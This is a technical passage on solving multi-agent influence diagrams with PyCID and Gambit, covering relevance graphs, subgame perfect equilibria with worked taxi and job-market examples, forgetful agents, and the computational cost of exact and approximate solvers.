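A common workaround in PyCID is to turn all decisions but one into chance nodes and apply the single-decision criteria. For value of information, this never misses a valuable observation, but it can produce false positives because the graph then allows the other decisions to follow bad rules. In the report-and-summary diagram, the workaround would count the report as potentially valuable for D₁, since a chance node in place of D₂ might follow the summary and ignore the report.

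None of the programs lists Lee and Bareinboim's test, and PyCID's last release is older than the 2024 result. For a small model with numbers, a user can find the exact value of information by trying every policy with the link and then without it, whether or not the agent has sufficient recall.

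## Computing equilibria and subgames when there are several agents

When a single agent remembers everything, a solver can work backwards from the last decision. In a game, an agent's best rule may depend on a rule that another agent has yet to choose, and the dependence can run both ways. PyCID therefore works out which decisions depend on which others, and solves decisions together only when they depend on each other.

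### Two games

*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of two self-driving taxis choosing between an expensive hotel and a cheap one next door. The leader stops outside one hotel, and the follower sees where the leader stopped before choosing. Guests of the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for the same guests. The diagram has two decisions, L for the leader and F for the follower, with an arrow from L to F and arrows from both decisions to each taxi's utility.

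The other game, which Fox (2024) uses throughout *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, is a job market adapted from the economist Michael Spence. A worker is hard-working or lazy (T), knows which, and decides whether to go to university (W). A firm's hiring system sees only whether the worker has a degree, and decides whether to offer a job (H). The worker's utility depends on T, W and H, and the firm's depends on T and H.

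### The reachability test and the relevance graph

Decision D relies on decision D′ if the best rule for D can change when the rule for D′ changes. A d-separation test detects this from the graph:

1. Add a new node Π with a single arrow into D′. It represents the rule used at D′.
2. Treat D, and everything its agent observes before choosing, as known.
3. Check whether the known variables d-separate Π from the utilities that D can affect and that belong to D's agent.

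If they don't, D relies on D′. In symbols, for a decision D that belongs to agent *i*, the condition is

$$\Pi_{D'} \not\perp\ U^i(D)\ \mid\ \mathrm{Pa}(D)\cup\{D\}$$

In the taxi game, the follower's decision doesn't rely on the leader's. The follower has seen L, which blocks every path from the leader's rule to the follower's utility, so the follower doesn't need to know how the leader chose it. The leader's decision does rely on the follower's, because nothing blocks the path from the follower's rule through F to the leader's utility.

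In the job market, each decision relies on the other. The worker needs to know how the firm treats graduates. The firm sees W but still needs to know the worker's rule. That rule and T both have arrows into W, so seeing W opens a path between them, and T affects the firm's utility. The firm can therefore learn about temperament from a degree only if it knows which kinds of worker get degrees.

The relevance graph has one node per decision and an arrow from D to D′ whenever D relies on D′. The taxi game's graph has a single arrow, L → F, and the job market's has arrows in both directions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* draws these arrows the opposite way, so readers should check the convention before comparing figures.

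As with the incentive criteria, only a negative result holds for all parameter values. The same test works for chance nodes. It shows that the firm needs to know the probability that a worker is lazy, whereas the worker, who has seen T, doesn't need it to respond to a given hiring rule.

### From the relevance graph to subgames

A subgame is a part of the diagram that can be solved by itself. If it contains a decision, it must also contain every decision, chance or utility node that the test identifies as relevant to that decision. If it contains two variables, it must also contain everything on any directed path between them.

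Decisions that rely on one another in a loop must belong to the same subgame. PyCID merges each such group into a single node, which produces a "condensed" relevance graph. This graph has no cycles, so at least one group relies on no other, and a solver can start there.

The variables outside a subgame still affect it, so one piece of the diagram usually gives several subgames, one for each setting of the outside variables with arrows into it. The follower's decision gives two subgames, one for each hotel the leader might have chosen. A subgame perfect equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium in every subgame that some set of policies could reach, including those the equilibrium never reaches.

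### PyCID's procedure

Hammond and colleagues adapted the procedure from an algorithm that Daphne Koller and Brian Milch published with the original multi-agent diagrams:

1. Build the relevance graph and merge each group of mutually dependent decisions.
2. Order the groups so that each comes after all the groups it relies on.
3. Take the next group in this order. If it has one decision, find the action with the highest expected utility in every context.
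4. If the group has several decisions, convert its subgame into a game tree and pass the tree to Gambit, which returns one or more equilibria.
5. Store the resulting decision rules, so that these decisions become chance nodes.
6. Return to step 3 until no groups are left.

When a subgame has several equilibria, the choice among them can change the solution of later groups. The published algorithm picks one and continues. Fox says PyCID's implementation instead finds almost all the subgame perfect equilibria, which means carrying each alternative forward.

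### Three equilibria in the taxi game

Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first in each pair:

| | Follower at expensive hotel | Follower at cheap hotel |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader at expensive hotel** | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| **Leader at cheap hotel** | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

The procedure solves for the follower first and then the leader, and neither step needs Gambit. If the leader is at the expensive hotel, the follower gets 3 at the cheap one and 2 at the expensive one, so it goes to the cheap one. If the leader is at the cheap hotel, the follower gets 5 at the expensive one and 1 at the cheap one, so it goes to the expensive one. The follower's best rule is therefore to take whichever hotel the leader did not choose. With that rule stored as a table for F, the leader gets 5 at the expensive hotel and 3 at the cheap one, so it chooses the expensive one.

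The follower has four deterministic rules and the leader has two actions, so there are eight combinations to check for Nash equilibria. Three pass:

| Leader | Follower's rule | Payoffs | Subgame perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Take the free hotel | 5, 3 | Yes |
| Expensive | Always cheap | 5, 3 | No |
| Cheap | Always expensive | 3, 5 | No |

Both failures involve a non-credible threat, a planned action that the agent would not want to carry out if the occasion arose. A follower that always goes to the expensive hotel is threatening to join the leader there. The leader therefore chooses the cheap hotel, where it gets 3 instead of 2. But if the leader went to the expensive hotel anyway, the follower would lose 1 by carrying out the threat.

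A follower that always goes to the cheap hotel is threatening to join a leader who stops there, which would give each of them a payoff of 1. The follower would do better to go to the expensive hotel and earn 5. The threat doesn't influence the leader, who prefers the expensive hotel in any case, so the outcome is the same as in the subgame perfect equilibrium. The follower's strategy still fails the definition of subgame perfection, which covers what agents would do in every subgame.

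### Ties that subgame perfection leaves open

A game can have several subgame perfect equilibria when an agent is indifferent. Hammond and colleagues describe a warehouse where one robot fetches orders, quickly or slowly, and another sees its speed and decides whether to patrol for breakages. Their expected payoffs, with the fetching robot's first, are:

| | Patrol | No patrol |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
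| **Slow** | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

The tidying robot's best rule is to patrol only if the fetching robot is quick. The fetching robot then gets a payoff of 2 at either speed, so the game has two deterministic subgame perfect equilibria.

A stricter standard, trembling hand perfection, requires the policies to remain sensible when agents make occasional mistakes. If the tidying robot does the wrong thing 1% of the time, being quick has an expected utility of 2.02 and being slow has 1.99, so only the equilibrium with the quick robot meets this standard. The procedure above stops at subgame perfection, so the first equilibrium it lists may fail the stricter standard. A PyCID user would have to check each one separately, for example by storing a rule with a small error rate and calculating expected utilities.

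### The job market with equal numbers of hard-working and lazy workers

A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one, and loses nothing by rejecting a lazy one. Half of all workers are hard-working.

W and H rely on each other, so the only subgame is the whole game. Going through the worker's four deterministic rules gives all the equilibria in which nobody randomises:

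- **Nobody goes to university.** The firm learns nothing from the lack of a degree. Hiring is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average and rejecting is worth −0.5, so the firm hires. Workers get the maximum of 5 and have no reason to change. The firm's rule for graduates never applies, so it can be either "hire" or "reject". This gives two equilibria.
- **Everybody goes to university.** The firm hires graduates for the same reason. If it also hired people without degrees, workers would stop studying, so it must reject them. This gives one equilibrium.
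- **Only hard workers go.** The firm hires graduates and rejects the rest. A lazy worker then gets 0, but would get 5 − 2 = 3 by going to university, so this is not an equilibrium.
- **Only lazy workers go.** The firm rejects graduates and hires the rest, so lazy workers would do better to stay away. This is not an equilibrium either.

The total of three agrees with the full solution by Hammond and colleagues, which also allows randomising. In their solution, if nobody studies, the firm can hire graduates with any probability. If everybody studies, it can hire people without degrees with any probability up to 0.6. In another equilibrium, lazy workers don't study, half of the hard workers do, and the firm hires all graduates and 80% of the others.

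All of these are subgame perfect because this game has no smaller subgame in which they could fail to be equilibria. The taxi game also has three deterministic equilibria, but subgame perfection rules out two of them.

### Why a diagram can have more subgames than its tree

In a game tree, a subgame is a branch that contains everything after its starting point and doesn't split an information set, a group of positions that the player can't tell apart. The hiring system can't distinguish a hard-working graduate from a lazy one. Its information sets therefore include positions from both the "hard-working" and "lazy" branches, so the only subgame is the whole tree.

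Fox changes the job so that the firm cares only about whether the worker has studied, which removes the arrow from T to the firm's utility. The firm still can't see T, so the tree keeps its shape and still has no proper subgame, meaning one smaller than the whole game. But in the diagram, the firm's decision no longer relies on the worker's, so the hiring decision becomes a subgame, with one version for graduates and one for everyone else.

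The difference can change which equilibria are subgame perfect. Suppose hiring a graduate is worth 3 to the firm, hiring anybody else is worth −2, and rejecting is worth 0. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm plans to reject everyone and nobody goes to university. A degree would cost the worker money without getting them a job, and the firm does best to reject people without one. This equilibrium is subgame perfect in the tree but not in the diagram, because the diagram has a subgame for graduates in which the firm would rather hire. In the remaining subgame perfect equilibrium, everybody goes to university and gets a job.

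Every subgame of the tree has a counterpart in the diagram, so a subgame perfect equilibrium of the diagram is always one of the tree too. But a subgame perfect equilibrium of the tree may not be one of the diagram, as happens here. A tree's subgame always includes everything that follows, while a diagram's subgame can leave out later events. An early decision can therefore be solved first if another agent's later choice doesn't affect its payoff.

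### Conversion to a game tree

The program builds a tree by ordering the variables so that causes come before effects, then splitting each branch into one new branch for each value of the next variable. It groups two positions for the same decision into one information set if the variables the agent observes when making that decision have the same values at both. It assigns each agent a total payoff at the end of each path through the tree.

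PyCID keeps the tree small by splitting only on decisions and on variables that some decision observes. It averages over the other variables when it calculates the payoffs. In the job market example, the tree splits on all three variables, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 endings, and the firm has four positions in two information sets. In the warehouse example, no agent knows when choosing whether an item breaks, so the tree has 4 endings instead of 8.

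Hammond and colleagues prove that the conversion preserves Nash equilibria. However, it discards part of the diagram's structure, so it is worth keeping the original diagram when exporting a tree.

### Gambit's solvers

The right Gambit algorithm depends on the number of players and on whether one equilibrium is enough.

| Solver | Players | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `enumpure` | Any number | Every equilibrium without randomising |
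| `enummixed` | Two | Every extreme equilibrium, from which the rest can be built by averaging |
| `lcp` | Two | At least one equilibrium, but not necessarily all |
| `lp` | Two, with payoffs that add up to a constant | One equilibrium |
| `simpdiv` | Any number | One approximate equilibrium |
| `logit` | Any number | One approximate equilibrium, found by starting from random play and making the players gradually more precise |
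| `gnm` | Any number | Usually one or more, depending on the starting point |
| `ipa` | Any number | One at most, and it may not converge |
| `liap` | Any number | Whatever a local search finds, possibly nothing |
| `enumpoly` | Any number | All isolated equilibria in most games, but it can miss continuous families |

`enumpure` can return an empty list even when a game has an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random.

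Long lists of equilibria also need interpretation. The taxi game has infinitely many equilibria, because a follower that intends to go to the expensive hotel can threaten to join the leader there with any probability of at least 2/3. By a hand count, `enummixed` should return four extreme equilibria for the taxi game and five for the job market, compared with three each from `enumpure`.

### PyCID's commands since version 0.8

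Hammond and colleagues print code for the job market, but it uses an older class name and lowercase function arguments. In the style of version 0.8.2, the model looks like this:

```python
game = pycid.MACID(
    [("T", "W"), ("T", "UW"), ("T", "UH"), ("W", "H"),
     ("W", "UW"), ("H", "UW"), ("H", "UH")],
    agent_decisions={1: ["W"], 2: ["H"]},
    agent_utilities={1: ["UW"], 2: ["UH"]},
)
game.add_cpds(
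    T=pycid.bernoulli(0.5),          # 1 = hard-working
    W=[0, 1],                        # 1 = university
    H=[0, 1],                        # 1 = job offer
    UW=lambda T, W, H: 5*H - W*(2 - T),
    UH=lambda T, H: 3*T*H - 2*(1 - T)*H - T*(1 - H),
)
equilibria = game.get_ne(solver="enumpure")
perfect = game.get_spe(solver="enumpure")
```

Agent 1 is the worker and agent 2 is the firm. Each equilibrium is a list of decision rules, and `game.add_cpds(*equilibria[0])` stores one of them in the model. The command `get_ne_in_sg` solves only the subgame containing the decisions the user lists. `help(pycid.MACID)` shows the exact commands in an installed copy.

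Both lists should have three entries for this game. For the taxi game, `get_ne` should return three entries and `get_spe` one. Running both games is a good test of an installation because only one of them splits into subgames.

It's safer to name the solver than to rely on the default, which probably depends on the number of agents. Fox gives these guarantees for PyCID as of 2024:

- It finds all deterministic subgame perfect equilibria in any game.
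- It finds all Nash equilibria if the smallest proper subgame has at most two agents.
- It finds at least one Nash equilibrium for any number of agents.

When a game has infinitely many equilibria, as the taxi game does, "all" can't mean a complete list. The last guarantee also can't hold for every game with forgetful agents, because some of these games have no equilibrium that PyCID's decision rules can express.

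### Games without an equilibrium because an agent forgets

John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if agents can use mixed policies. An agent with a mixed policy draws a complete plan at random before the game starts and then follows it. A diagram's decision rules describe a behavioural policy, which randomises separately at each decision. An agent with perfect recall can achieve the same results with either kind of policy, but a forgetful agent may not be able to.

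Hammond and colleagues give an example that works like a variant of matching pennies. Ann lays down two coins, forgetting the first before she lays the second. Bob lays down one coin without seeing hers. If Ann's coins show different sides, she loses 2. If they show the same side, she wins 1 when Bob's coin matches them and loses 1 when it doesn't. Bob's payoffs are the negatives of hers.

Suppose Ann's first coin shows heads with probability *p* and her second with probability *q*. Bob must be willing to randomise, since if he always showed one side, Ann would match it with both coins and he would want to switch. He is willing only if two heads are as likely as two tails, so *pq* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which means *p* + *q* = 1. The probability that Ann's coins differ is then

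$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q = p^2+(1-p)^2 \ \ge\ \tfrac12$$

Ann's wins and losses from matching coins cancel out, so she loses at least 1 on average. But whatever Bob does, at least one of the plans "two heads" and "two tails" would give her an average of at least 0. She would therefore gain by changing her policy, so no equilibrium exists in behavioural policies. An equilibrium does exist in mixed policies, where Ann plans two heads or two tails with equal probability and Bob picks a side at random.

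This can produce a misleading result in software. If a program converts Ann's mixed equilibrium strategy into a separate rule for each coin, both rules are "heads with probability 0.5". The coins then differ half the time, and Ann's expected utility is −1 instead of 0. Comparing the expected utility of the stored rules with the one Gambit reports would catch the error.

If the real agent could coordinate its choices, the user can add a chance node for a private coin flip and draw arrows from it to both of Ann's decisions. Ann can then follow the flip in both decisions, which restores the equilibrium.

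An agent has sufficient recall when the relevance graph over its own decisions has no cycle. Ann lacks sufficient recall because her best rule for each coin depends on her rule for the other. If every agent in a game has sufficient recall, the game has an equilibrium in behavioural policies and at least one subgame perfect equilibrium. Otherwise, it may have no subgame perfect equilibrium, even in mixed policies.

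Perfect recall implies sufficient recall, so a game with perfect recall must have an equilibrium. The open report describes PyCID failing on such a game. Unless the user asked only for deterministic equilibria, the failure must come from the software or from how the model was entered. A user with the same problem could build and solve the tree directly in Gambit.

### Why an agent cares about a decision

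An equilibrium specifies what agents do but doesn't explain why a particular choice matters to them. In 2007, Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal identified four "reasoning patterns", each with its own graphical criterion:

- **Direct effect.** The decision affects the agent's own utility without going through anybody else's decision.
- **Manipulation.** The decision changes another agent's payoffs, and so leads that agent to act in a way that helps the first.
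- **Signalling.** The agent knows something that another agent doesn't, and its decision lets the other agent draw conclusions about it.
- **Revealing or denying.** The decision controls what another agent finds out about something that the first agent may not know either.

The worker in the job market has a direct effect pattern, because studying lowers the worker's payoff, and a signalling pattern, because the firm can learn about the worker's temperament from a degree. The leading taxi has a direct effect pattern and can also manipulate, since its position changes what each hotel is worth to the follower. PyCID's `get_reasoning_patterns` command finds these patterns from the graph. Knowing the pattern can be more useful to a designer than knowing the equilibrium, because a system that can affect its reward by changing an overseer's payoffs deserves a closer look whatever the equilibrium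 is.

### Interventions that agents do and don't know about

Suppose a government sends every worker to university. The effect on workers depends on whether the firm knows about this before it chooses its hiring rule.

If the firm doesn't know about the intervention, the intervention is post-policy, and the firm keeps the rule it already had. University costs the average worker 1.5. If the original equilibrium was "nobody studies" and the firm hires graduates with probability *q*, the average worker gets 5*q* − 1.5. This is −1.5 if the firm rejects all graduates and 3.5 if it hires them all. Hammond and colleagues give only these two values, but *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, so every value in between is also possible. In all the other equilibria the firm hires every graduate, so the average worker gets 3.5.

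If the firm does know, the intervention is pre-policy. A degree then gives no information about temperament, so the firm does best by hiring every graduate, and the average worker gets 3.5. Informing the firm therefore replaces the range of answers with a single one and raises the workers' worst-case average by 5.

PyCID handles the post-policy case directly. The user stores each equilibrium in turn and calculates the effect:

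```python
for rules in equilibria:
    game.add_cpds(*rules)
    print(game.expected_utility({}, agent=1, intervention={"W": 1}))
```

The output should be −1.5 for one of the three deterministic equilibria and 3.5 for the other two. Reporting only one value would hide that the answer depends on which equilibrium the agents were in.

For the pre-policy case, the user turns W into a chance node with `make_chance`, gives it a table that always selects university, restores the list of actions for H and calls `get_ne` again. If only some agents know about an intervention, the user can keep the stored rules of the others and solve again only for those who know.

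PyCID doesn't cover counterfactual questions, such as what a particular worker without a degree would have earned with one. These questions generally require structural models, which the library lacks. In a game, they also require an assumption about whether the agents would have reached the same equilibrium.

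## How large a model can be solved

A program may solve a diagram with a thousand nodes in seconds but never finish one with thirty nodes. The running time depends on how many parents each node has, how much each agent observes, how interconnected the graph is and, in a game, how many decisions rely on one another. Users can estimate all of these by hand before running the program.

### Tables, contexts, treewidth and game trees

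A chance node with ten two-valued parents needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probability distributions, one for each combination of their values. With twenty parents, it needs more than a million. Writing a short function instead of a table doesn't reduce this number in PyCID, because the library expands the function into the full table.

A yes-or-no decision with five yes-or-no observations has 2⁵ = 32 contexts and 2³² possible decision rules, about 4.3 billion. A solver that can choose the best action in each context separately needs 64 evaluations, two per context. A brute-force search may have to try every rule if the best rule for this decision depends on the rule for another, and vice versa. If the other decision also has five observations, there are 2⁶⁴ pairs of rules. At a million evaluations a second, trying 2³² rules takes 72 minutes and trying 2⁶⁴ pairs takes about 585,000 years.

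Each evaluation is a probability calculation, and the amount of computation it needs depends on the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from a tree. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) defines treewidth using the cliques, or groups of variables, from which solvers build junction trees. It is the number of variables in the largest clique, minus one, when the variables are grouped to keep that clique as small as possible. If every variable has two values and the treewidth is *w*, the largest table has 2^(*w*+1) entries.

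A chain of 1,000 binary variables has a treewidth of 1, so a solver needs only 999 tables with four entries each. A 20-by-20 grid, in which each variable affects its neighbours to the right and below, has only 400 variables, but its treewidth is at least 20, so the solver's largest table has at least 2²¹ entries, or about 2.1 million. For a 40-by-40 grid, the largest table has at least 2⁴¹ entries, or about 2.2 trillion.

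Game trees grow fastest. A tree that splits on 30 two-valued variables has 2³⁰ endings, just over a billion. Storing two players' payoffs at eight bytes each would take 17 gigabytes, and each additional two-valued variable doubles that.

### Why the incentive criteria stay cheap

The incentive criteria don't require these computations because they use only the arrows. A d-separation test is a search through the graph that follows each arrow at most a few times, and the number of values a variable can take doesn't affect how long it runs. In a diagram with 1,000 nodes and 5,000 arrows, testing every node takes about 1,000 searches of several thousand steps each, which takes seconds in a fast language and perhaps minutes in Python.

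A program can lose this advantage if it lists every path instead of searching the graph. For example, a row of twenty diamonds, where the route divides in two and rejoins twenty times, has 61 nodes but 2²⁰ paths, more than a million.

A designer can check incentives on a diagram that is far too large to solve, then specify probabilities and utilities only for the part where the incentives look worrying.

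### Forgetful agents are hard even on simple graphs

For one agent with perfect recall, the computation needed to find the best policy grows exponentially with treewidth, much as it does for an ordinary probability calculation. Perfect recall can increase the treewidth, because a late decision may have to take into account everything the agent has observed.

Low treewidth does not guarantee that a model can be solved quickly when the agent forgets. Mauá and colleagues proved that finding the best policy in a LIMID is NP-hard even if the treewidth is two, no variable has more than three values, and the graph has no loops even ignoring the directions of the arrows. A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

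The proof uses one of those problems, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. The corresponding diagram describes a token that starts at *x*, *y* or *z* with equal probability. For each number on the list, the agent puts the number in group *x* or group *y*, without seeing the token or remembering its earlier choices. If the chosen group matches the token's position, the token may move to *z*, and this is more likely for larger numbers. The agent earns 1 if the token ends at *z*.

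Let *s* be the sum of group *x*, scaled so that the whole list adds up to 2. The expected utility is then

$$1-\tfrac13\left(2^{-s}+2^{-(2-s)}\right)$$

which reaches its maximum of 2/3 when *s* = 1, that is, when the two groups are equal. The list 1, 2, 3, 4 splits evenly into 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the best policy gets 0.6667. The best split of 1, 1, 1, 5 is 5 against 3, which gets 0.6616. Anyone who can compute the best expected utility can therefore tell whether an even split exists.

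Calculating the value of one policy is easy here, but finding the best policy is hard because a list of *n* numbers has 2ⁿ policies, and whether a choice is good depends on all the other choices. Letting the agent remember its choices wouldn't make the problem easier, because its last decision would then have 2ⁿ⁻¹ contexts.

Accepting a slightly worse policy doesn't make the problem easy in general either. Mauá and colleagues show that no fast method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best expected utility unless P = NP. However, a fast method with guaranteed accuracy does exist if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable stay below fixed limits. Keeping variables to two or three values therefore saves memory and also helps make guaranteed approximation feasible.

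### What makes games harder

In a game, it can be hard even to check a proposed solution. Fox first considers the problem of deciding whether an agent can get more than a given payoff when every other agent's policy is fixed. For diagrams in general, this problem is NP^PP-complete. It involves searching through policies and doing a hard probability calculation for each one tried. Low treewidth makes the probability calculation easy, but the search remains, so the problem is still NP-complete. It becomes easy if the agent also has few decisions and few observations at each decision.

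Checking whether a set of policies is a Nash equilibrium is about equally hard, because it requires showing that no agent can gain by changing its policy. If agents forget, deciding whether an equilibrium in behavioural policies exists is NEXPTIME-hard. This is a stronger result than NP-hardness because it rules out a fast general method even if NP problems turn out to have one.

An equilibrium in mixed policies always exists, but finding one is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general way to find it. Fox argues that any payoff table can be written as a diagram with one decision node and one utility node per agent, so diagrams are at least as hard to solve as payoff tables. Blum, Shelton and Koller (2011) prove in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* that finding any equilibrium beyond a single trivial one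 is NP-hard in this kind of game.

Fox also identifies games that are easy to solve. If the relevance graph has no cycles, each decision has few observations, and best responses are easy to compute, a solver can find a deterministic equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The taxi game's relevance graph has no cycles, but the job market's does.

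A different kind of solution, which Fox calls a MAID correlated equilibrium, can be easier to compute. A mediator privately recommends an action to each agent as its decision comes up and stops advising any agent that disobeys. The recommendations form an equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying. With low treewidth and sufficient recall, a solver can find one in polynomial time, even if the decisions rely on one another in a loop.

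In Fox's example, Alice is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and sends Bob one of two free signals before he decides whether to hire her. Without a mediator, Bob never hires her, and the payoffs are 0 for Alice and 6 for Bob. The mediator picks a signal at random, reveals it to Alice only if she is hard-working, and tells Bob to hire her if she sends it. A lazy Alice has to guess the signal, so Bob hires every hard-working Alice and half of the lazy ones, and the payoffs rise to 3.5 and 6.5.

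This method is useful only if something in the real situation can act as the mediator. The Gambit solvers that PyCID calls search for Nash equilibria, so a user would have to program the method separately.

### Measured times for games

Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, argue that payoff tables and game trees obscure much of the structure of real games. In a 2001 test of this idea, they modelled landowners who choose what to build on plots along both sides of a road. Each owner sees some of the earlier choices. Only owners directly across the road from each other have mutually dependent decisions, so the game splits into pairs of owners, however long the road is.

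With four plots, the game tree has 6,561 endings, but the full payoff table needs more than 10²⁷ entries. With 34 plots, the tree would have 3⁶⁸ endings. Koller and Milch solved that game in about 1 hour and 21 minutes, using Gambit to solve each pair.

Fox timed PyCID and Gambit on games with one to nine agents, each of whom places a coin heads or tails up. The first agent earns 1 if every coin shows heads, and the others play matching pennies in pairs. In the diagram, each pair is a subgame, so PyCID can solve the nine-agent game as four two-player games followed by one simple choice. The game tree has no proper subgame. With nine agents, solving the diagram was about a thousand times faster than solving the tree, averaged over seven runs.

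The tree in that test is small, with at most 2⁹ = 512 endings. Solving it takes so long because Gambit has to find a randomised equilibrium for nine players at once. A user who counts only a tree's endings can therefore badly underestimate the computation needed. Fox also designed these games to split into subgames, so the result doesn't show how fast PyCID would be on a typical model. When neither the diagram nor the tree has proper subgames, Fox expects them to take a similar time to solve.

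Blum and colleagues tackled games that don't split at all. Their method starts by changing the payoffs so much that the equilibrium is obvious. It then removes the change little by little and tracks how the equilibrium moves. At each step it needs to know how every agent's payoff responds to small changes in the others' policies, and it calculates this on a junction tree instead of a game tree. The cost of this calculation is at most proportional to

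$$\ell^2 d^3 + u\,n\,d^4$$

where ℓ is the number of cliques, *d* the number of entries in the largest clique's table, *u* the number of utility nodes and *n* the number of agents. Adding one two-valued variable to the largest clique doubles *d* and multiplies the second term by 16. If the cliques stay small, adding agents is fairly cheap.

Blum and colleagues ran the method on chains of 2 to 21 agents, in which each agent's payoff depends on its neighbours, and on a two-stage road game of sizes 2 to 9. The largest road game has 26 chance and decision nodes, so its tree would have 2²⁶ endings, about 67 million. They could run Gambit only on the smaller games, because the larger ones needed too much time and memory. They used a computer with 2 gigabytes of memory and a version of Gambit from around 2004, so today's limit is higher, but a tree still doubles in size with each added two-valued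 variable.

Their method has no guaranteed running time because the number of steps can't be predicted, and it sometimes cycles and has to restart. Gambit's `gnm` solver belongs to the same family but works on payoff tables, so it doesn't benefit from the diagram's structure.

### An exact solver for forgetful agents

Multiple policy updating, a solver developed by Mauá and colleagues, also avoids trying every policy. It builds policies piece by piece and discards a piece as soon as another is at least as good in every situation that could follow.

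In one example, a dispatcher decides separately whether to send each of three fire crews. Each crew costs 1. Success is worth 3.5 and requires all three crews, so sending everyone is worth 0.5 and sending no one is worth 0. Single policy updating gets stuck at 0 because sending one crew alone only adds a cost.

Multiple policy updating starts with the first crew. Sending it is worth 2.5 if both other crews go and −1 otherwise, while holding it back is worth 0 in either case. Neither option is always better, so the solver keeps both. It then adds the second crew:

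| First two crews | If the third goes | If the third stays |
|---|---|---|
| Send both | 1.5 | −2 |
| Send one | −1 | −1 |
| Send neither | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, sending one crew is worse than sending neither, so the solver drops that option. Adding the third crew's cost to the remaining options shows that sending all three is best.

This saves little with three crews but a great deal in larger models. Mauá and colleagues generated 1,620 random diagrams and gave each solver up to 12 hours per diagram. Multiple policy updating solved about 96% of them, including some with around 10⁶⁴ policies, and never kept more than about a million partial policies at a time. An integer-programming method that Cassio de Campos and Qiang Ji published in 2008 solved 68%, none with more than about 10²⁵ policies.

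In the table below, the size of a decision is its number of options multiplied by its number of contexts. Each method's average time covers only the diagrams that method solved.

| Decisions | Chance nodes | Largest decision allowed | Integer programming | Multiple policy updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 12 | 96% solved, 1,175 s | 100% solved, 0.05 s |
| 20 | 58 | 16 | 11% solved, 11,895 s | 100% solved, 2 s |
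| 30 | 88 | 12 | None solved | 100% solved, 230 s |
| 20 | 8 | 16 | 30% solved, 9,660 s | 100% solved, 29 s |
| 20 | 8 | 32 | None solved | 76% solved, 1,592 s |
| 20 | 8 | 64 | None solved | None solved |

The last three rows differ only in how much each decision can observe, and the success rate falls from 100% to zero. A yes-or-no decision with five yes-or-no observations has a size of 2 × 32 = 64, the size at which both methods failed. Multiple policy updating solved every model with 30 decisions and 88 chance nodes when there were fewer observations. For a forgetful agent, reducing the observations per decision therefore matters more than reducing the number of nodes.

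The random diagrams had a treewidth of at most about 10, and real models may be easier or harder than random ones.

### Integer programming, bounds and local search

Integer programming represents a policy with 0-or-1 variables, one for each action in each context, and requires exactly one variable per context to equal 1. A general-purpose optimiser then searches for the values that give the highest expected utility. DecisionProgramming.jl, a Julia package, builds such programs from influence diagrams. This approach suits problems with side constraints, such as a budget that covers several decisions, because the user can add them to the program.

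If the optimiser runs out of time, it usually still reports the best policy it has found and an upper limit on what any policy could achieve, so the user knows how much a longer run might gain. The times in the table are a poor guide to the speed of integer programming today, because optimisers have improved a great deal since 2012.

Upper limits can also speed up a search, through a method called branch and bound. The solver fixes some decision rules, gives the agent extra information for the remaining decisions, and solves the resulting easier problem. This gives an upper limit on the value of any policy that includes the fixed rules. If the limit is below the value of a policy already found, the solver can skip all of those policies. The method works well when the extra information adds little value, as in the pig breeder's problem, and badly when the limits are loose.

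Local search, such as single policy updating, is faster but doesn't guarantee how close its result is to the optimum. Mauá and colleagues compared its results with the true optimum on random chain-shaped diagrams. Most were within 10% of the best expected utility. But when the diagrams had ten decisions and 20 values per variable, a quarter of the results fell short by 10% or more, and the worst errors in the experiments reached about 70%. The exact solver took less than three seconds on each of these diagrams, so it makes sense to try an exact method first.

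### Making a model smaller

The best first step in shrinking a model is to delete observations that are not requisite, because this does not lower the maximum expected utility when there is a single decision-maker with sufficient recall. If a decision has ten yes-or-no observations and the graph shows that six are useless, deleting those six reduces the number of contexts from 1,024 to 16. In a game, the same deletion can remove some equilibria, because agents may use an irrelevant signal to coordinate.

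Adding nodes can often split a large table into smaller ones. Suppose an alarm sounds if at least one of ten sensors is triggered. A single alarm node with all ten sensors as parents needs 1,024 distributions, one for each combination of sensor states. A chain of nine nodes, each combining the result so far with one more sensor, needs 36, four per node. Similarly, if a utility is the sum of ten terms that each depend on a different two-valued variable, using a separate utility node for each term reduces the numbers needed from 1,024 to 20.

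Merging values also reduces the number of contexts. Five observations give 243 contexts with three values each, but 32 with two. The safest approach is to merge only what the agent sees, by adding a node for the coarse version of each observation and linking that node, rather than the original, to the decision. A single decision-maker can't gain from seeing less, so the best expected utility in the coarser model is a lower limit on the original's. Merging the values of the underlying quantity can raise or lower the best expected utility. In the earlier test-score example, using two bins instead of four raised it from 0.875 to 1.

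For games, it helps to check the relevance graph before computing an equilibrium. A large group of mutually dependent decisions will take up most of the solving time, and the group may be that large only because the model is missing one information link. If the real agent does observe the variable, adding the link makes the model more accurate and easier to solve.

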